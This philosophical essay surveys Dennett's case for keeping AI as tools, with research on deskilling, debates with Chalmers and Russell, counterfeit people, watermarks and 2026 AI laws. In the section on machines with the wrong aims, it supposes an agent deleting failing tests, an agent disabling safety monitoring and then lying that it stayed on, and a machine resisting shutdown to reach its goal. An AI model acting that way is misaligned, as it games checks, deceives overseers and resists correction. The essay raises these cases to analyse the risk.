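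*Should You Use AI for a Task?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "work tasks", where only the result matters, and "gym tasks", which are pointless unless the person doing them learns something. It classifies tasks instead of machines, which suits chatbots better because a student can ask the same chatbot to write an essay or to criticise one.

Education researchers have tested something very close to this. In a review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) found 52 papers strong enough to test cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. The reviewers distinguish between students using AI to produce work and using it to support their learning.

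The evidence on using AI to produce work mostly supports Dennett's worry. Barcaui found that Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. Rismanchian and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, students on an online mathematics platform spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems that used graphs. In supervised tests, they did relatively worse on the type that was easy to paste.

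Teachers can also use AI as a bulldozer, and this can harm their students. Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers in Türkiye an AI tool. The teachers used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the tool. Test scores fell among students of the lower-performing teachers. The study does not establish that the lack of revision caused these declines.

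Results for learning support are less consistent. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic, and those with AI knew more immediately and a week later. Several other studies found no benefit over ordinary materials or online practice. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle schools. The tutor improved results on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This fits the gym comparison well, since those pupils could not skip the practice.

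Cao and colleagues found that students who received the correct answer and an explanation straight away later scored higher than those whose chatbot offered encouragement and hints first, although the second group reported more mental effort. This fits the comparison with building muscle less well, because effort builds muscle fairly reliably, while a student can work hard at a problem and learn little from it.

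The review therefore supports Dennett's worry about bulldozers more strongly than his hopes for the alternative. Students can become less able to work alone when AI does their work for them, and AI designed to teach them doesn't reliably improve their skills. Walker and colleagues also found no evidence yet on whether the gains last, and most of the new studies took place outside schools, mainly in universities.

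### Haven't people always depended on tools?

In his 2017 interview with Living on Earth, Dennett warned that an electronic blackout would send us back to the nineteenth century. The philosopher Alva Noë replied in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*. Noë thought the fear was realistic and in one respect too mild, because we would lack the know-how of people who lived in the nineteenth century. But he also pointed out that humans have depended on technology for as long as our species has existed. He argued that its collapse at any time in our history would have meant "radical reorganization" and not quite our doom.

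Dennett could accept most of this. In his theory, thinking tools made human minds what they are, so depending on them can't be a mistake in itself. Not every lost skill is worth worrying about, either. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

Maden suggests that AI differs from a tractor because it replaces comprehension rather than only labour. This distinction isn't quite enough, since calculators also took over mental work, and people still understand arithmetic because schools kept teaching it. The danger depends on whether enough people keep a skill for the rest to rely on them.

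Noë suggested that the present situation might be new because we are so densely networked. The fire at Alexandria destroyed one library, but he could imagine someone deleting every library in a world where they are all online. Skills can become vulnerable in the same way. A doctor who has lost her ability to spot unusual cases can ask a colleague, but the colleague may have lost it too if both have spent ten years following the same machine's advice.

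Dennett similarly asked in the interview who would still know how to shoe a horse or build a steam engine. He did not expect everyone to learn these things. A society needs only some people who know how to do them, as long as others can find those people in time.

### Results that few people understand

Dennett also described AI in that interview as "oracle boxes", which give us answers that we have very good reasons to believe but can't fully trace. Mathematics now provides an especially clear example. AI systems can write long proofs in a formal language, and another program, a proof checker, can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Like Turing's machine, the checker does this without understanding its subject.

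Over-trust is a small problem here. Once people have checked that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, they have better reason to believe the result than to believe most proofs that only humans have checked. But they may still not know *why* it is true. Mathematicians care about this partly because the idea behind one proof often helps with the next problem. Until somebody works out that idea, a machine-made proof has something like a free-floating rationale.

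Richard Feynman wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." According to bbnotes, Dennett thought this maxim was becoming obsolete because people now create things without necessarily understanding them, through processes they can't follow in detail.

He was less worried about the limits of any single mind, because he thought a community could share the work of understanding. His example was Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles relied on mathematics that many others had developed and tested, and their expertise also made it possible to check the proof, though people celebrate it as the achievement of a solitary genius. On this view, no one has to understand a whole subject as long as somebody understands each part and can explain it to the others.

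But a community can share only the understanding that some of its members have, and a machine-made proof may contain long passages that nobody has understood. People can study those passages afterwards, as biologists did with the termite mound, perhaps with an AI system to help explain them. To do this, mathematicians need enough practice with proofs of their own to recognise an important idea. They get much of that practice as students, from exercises that a chatbot can now do for them.

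## Can AI be kept a tool, as he proposed?

Dennett's answer to both over-trust and loss of skill was to keep AI systems as tools and make sure nobody mistakes them for anything more. In the 2019 debate that Brockman published, Dennett's slogan was "intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues". He said that a colleague can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision. A program faces none of the consequences that a surgeon may face for giving a colleague bad advice, such as having to explain herself or losing her licence.

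In his WIRED essay, Dennett describes challenging his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. People can make credible promises because they have something to lose by breaking them. A robot has very little to lose, even if it understands the clauses. Locking it up hardly affects it, and dismantling it doesn't kill it if somebody has kept a copy of the software. Dennett imagines people who could copy themselves this way, and so could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and return on Sunday from Friday's backup.

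Nobody can lock up a company, but companies can also sign contracts because they can lose money. A court could in principle fine an AI that needed money to pursue its goals. But engineers would first have to build an AI that tries to keep what it has, and in his Big Think talk Dennett advised them to leave out "ulterior motives, purposes, a drive to exist". Having something to lose would make an AI's promises credible, but it would also give the AI a reason to protect itself.

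### From ridicule to watermarks

Maden quotes several of the book's remedies, some of which need no law. Dennett wanted people to "expose and ridicule all gratuitous anthropomorphism", meaning needless human touches such as cute voices and canned jokes. He also wanted advertisers to be legally required to list a system's known shortcomings, as drug companies list side effects. Deliberately hiding those shortcomings would count as fraud, and people who created or used an AI that impersonates a human being would go to jail.

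The WIRED essay adds duties for users. Operators of powerful systems would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and a bond, a financial guarantee against the harm they might cause. Insurers would then press developers to search for weaknesses. To earn the licence, an operator would take a reversed Turing test. In Turing's original, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed answers from a person's, and Dennett regretted that this rewards deception. In his version, the operator is tested as the judge and must find the system's gaps to get a licence.

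Licensing might work for hospital staff who run a diagnostic system, but no government could realistically license everyone who asks a chatbot for advice. Dennett also thought operators would have to learn to resist treating an apparent person as a person. He called this "an ugly talent" and expected even the best operators to befriend their tools occasionally.

By 2023, when chatbots could converse fluently, he was much more alarmed. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called *counterfeit people*, his term for AI systems that pass as human, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them on. He modelled his technical proposal on the EURion Constellation, a pattern on banknotes that copying machines recognise. Developers would put a similar hidden watermark in whatever an AI produces, and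 manufacturers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects it and interrupts with a warning. People who disabled the watermarks would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for any misuse of their products.

Dennett admitted that the banknote system isn't foolproof, but said that beating it is rarely worth the effort. Beating an AI watermark may be much easier. Anyone who can download a model and run it privately can remove the step that adds the mark. The scheme would therefore flag AI output from law-abiding companies more reliably than output from fraudsters, and people might trust a fake message because no warning appeared.

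Watermarks are also meant for people who don't know they are dealing with a machine, whereas the book is mostly about people who know and trust it too much anyway. The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments knew they were consulting a chatbot, and most still accepted its wrong answers. They needed to know where it was likely to fail, which is what Dennett's list of shortcomings was for.

### Who would keep a person in the loop?

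Chalmers called the idea of AI as a tool "a beautiful vision" but doubted it was realistic. His example in Brockman's transcript was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Tesla had already introduced a button that let the car follow the route itself on some roads. An army might likewise begin with AI that only advises soldiers about targets. But in a serious war, the side that waited for a person to approve each shot would be slower, so it would be under great pressure to stop waiting. Chalmers expected the same in finance and science.

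Dennett accepted that this was "a real and important issue". If market pressure did lead to genuinely autonomous AI, he said, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". He offered no way to resist the pressure. He took comfort because he thought such machines were far off, but his fear was that people could give existing ones "more autonomy than they can handle".

Dennett and Chalmers meant different things by autonomy. For Chalmers, a system is autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Dennett equated autonomy with free will, which *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) describes as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. This includes protecting that control from anyone who would turn you into a puppet. A coding agent has almost no autonomy in Dennett's sense, since whoever writes its instructions can redirect it, but it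 already has some in Chalmers's sense. Chalmers's sense is the one that matters for safety because it concerns what a system can do.

Chalmers has turned out to be right about the incentives. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and customers want them because nobody has to direct each step. A programmer could insist on approving every command, but an agent that needs approval 500 times in an afternoon saves very little work. After the first fifty requests, many people would click "yes" without reading, so they would no longer be making the decisions even though they still approved each command.

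### Capable machines with the wrong aims

During the debate, Brockman read out a question from Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist. Dennett seemed to divide AI systems into conscious beings and tools, and Russell asked whether there was a middle ground, such as a program with explicit goals in the real world that could be "arbitrarily competent" but not conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious and explained what consciousness would add. He did not say what such a system might do in pursuit of its goals.

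Yet a machine can do harm without feeling resentment if its goal differs from what people meant and it has enough ability to pursue it. Chalmers gave the example of a developer who wants people to be happy, measures happiness by smiles, and gets a machine that plasters smiles on everyone's faces. In a more ordinary case, a programmer tells an agent to make all the tests pass, and the agent could satisfy the instruction by deleting the failing ones. A more capable agent can find more of these shortcuts, including some that its user would never think to forbid.

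Leaving out a drive to exist doesn't fully solve the problem either. Russell has argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody builds that reason in, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

The book says little about the danger of a system with the wrong aims. It concentrates on machines that understand less than people suppose, and its remedies expose gaps in competence, which a system with the wrong aims may not have. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, seem to have published few direct replies to the book, and Russell's question is the closest to one.

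Dennett saw part of the problem. He told the audience in Brooklyn that one way to build agents was to install goals and rules from the top down, which he thought brittle and much harder than people assume. The other was to let the systems evolve and learn, in which case "we will not be in control". Developers now rely heavily on learning and add written instructions afterwards.

Written instructions can't cover everything. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a job overnight, but the company's safety monitoring keeps pausing the work. The agent might treat the order as permission to switch off the monitoring, and then report that it had left the monitoring on.

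Persistence at its task would be enough to make the agent do this, even if it did not want freedom or power. Russell raised that possibility in his question. An employee who disabled the monitoring and lied about it would probably be fired. Nobody can punish an agent that way, so the company has to be held responsible for what it does, as Dennett's proposals on liability would require.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, offer a name for Russell's middle ground, the "agentic tool". They define it as a system that pursues goals people have specified and acts with some autonomy, without assuming it has human-like motives or moral responsibility. This definition is consistent with Dennett's view of who is responsible, but not with his hope that a tool would only advise, leaving people to act.

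The philosopher Andy Clark thought both speakers had overlooked action. In *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019), he complains that the systems they discussed were rather passive, trained on data to do one set job. Animals also act to learn. A chicken bobs its head to judge depth, and a person entering a dark room switches on the light. In a comment on the debate for Brockman's website, Clark contrasts passive systems with active ones that have only a broad aim and form their own goals as they explore. He thought only active systems might become conscious, and that they could become friends or "genuine enemies". They worried him most, though he still hoped to see them built.

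Today's agents fall somewhere between Clark's two types. A coding agent may run a program to see how it fails, which is acting in order to learn, but a person has usually chosen the task. Even this limited exploration makes Dennett's list of shortcomings harder to write. A drug has much the same effects from one packet to the next, so its maker can test it and print the side effects. An agent's next action depends on what it has just found out, and its developer can't test every situation it might encounter.

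### Are counterfeit people like counterfeit money?

Several philosophers thought the 2023 essay contradicted Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system is a believer of a sort if it is useful to treat it as one. A commenter at Daily Nous asked what Dennett could say to someone who finds it useful to treat a chatbot as a real person. Others replied that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. A chess program has beliefs in his sense, but nobody considers it a person. A chatbot could likewise have beliefs and still be a counterfeit person.

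The comparison with money is easier to attack. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023), a former student of Dennett's, takes the danger seriously but argues that rulers punished forgery so harshly mainly because it threatened their own power. False coins sometimes helped trade when real ones were scarce, and the death penalty for forgery disappeared in the nineteenth century as power passed to parliaments. Schliesser also rejects the essay's claim that democracy depends on well-informed voters, because parties, the press and interest groups make up for much of what voters don't know. He fears that governments trying to keep out fake people could overreact and create a surveillance society.

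The history gives us reason to doubt "horrific penalties", but not that people should know when they are talking to a machine. The point about democracy is less reassuring, because parties and newspapers also have to work out what real people think, and a politician whose office receives 10,000 invented letters is no better placed to do that than the voters. I think the risk of surveillance is the strongest of the three objections, because the surest way to prove that an account belongs to a person is to make its owner show identification.

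John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, suspects that academics are alarmed by generative AI partly because it threatens their status. Several early studies found that it helped less skilled workers most, which would reduce the advantage of highly educated people. Danaher presents this as speculation, and it wouldn't refute Dennett even if it were true. More importantly, he argues that AI can threaten people's freedom without resembling a person. A video feed can shape what someone believes without imitating a person, so a ban on counterfeit people wouldn't cover it.

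### How convincing is the imitation?

Danaher suggests that an experiment involving Dennett may have contributed to his unease. Anna Strasser, Eric Schwitzgebel and a colleague trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on Dennett's writings, and asked him and the model the same ten philosophical questions. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 425 people tried to pick Dennett's answer out of five, four of which came from the model, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, and people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

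The experts did better than chance, but they still chose a machine's answer about half the time. They saw only finished answers, and the task might have been easier if they could have asked follow-up questions. But they knew that four of the five answers were fake, while a person reading a message online gets no such warning. GPT-3 is also several generations old now.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested which features make a chatbot seem human by comparing eight designs that combined a human or machine-like photo, name and way of speaking. People rated the fully human design as more human than one that had a human photo and name but spoke like a machine. The way the chatbot spoke therefore mattered most, which supports Dennett's particular dislike of perky asides. But the effect was small, and differences between the designs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in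 ratings.

Making a chatbot seem more human does not always make people trust it more. In an experiment with 2,400 people, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) found that a more human appearance and a more sociable manner each made a chatbot seem more human, and that combining them had the largest effect. But the effects on trust and engagement varied by country. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that simulated chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user came across as less likeable, less human and less trustworthy. Some of the "Disneyfication" that Dennett complained of may therefore put people off.

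People in that study also found chatbots less likeable, and trusted their abilities less, when the chatbots mentioned being an AI. Dennett would have welcomed the loss of trust where people had trusted chatbots too much. But a company that voluntarily discloses that its chatbot is an AI may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### What the law requires in 2026

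Two laws now require part of what Dennett asked for. One is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required developers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is already obvious. The article also requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. This is close to Dennett's watermark, but phone manufacturers don't have to install anything that displays a warning. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but there are no jail terms.

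California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must say clearly that it is artificial. The operator must also remind users it knows are children, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law doesn't cover ordinary customer-service bots.

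The laws do much less about gaps in competence. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them, but not to the public. California requires operators to warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some children. Neither law requires the long public list Dennett wanted of questions a system can't responsibly answer.

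Both laws also generally allow a chatbot to sound as human as its developer likes, provided that people know what it is. Freire and colleagues caution that knowing this may not stop people from responding as though it had a human mind. Dennett had seen this happen at MIT, where he worked on a robot called Cog. He once took a teaching assistant to see it. She knew that Cog was a machine, and its arm was clamped to a bench, detached from its body. But when she shook its hand, the arm moved so smoothly that she screamed, "It's alive!"
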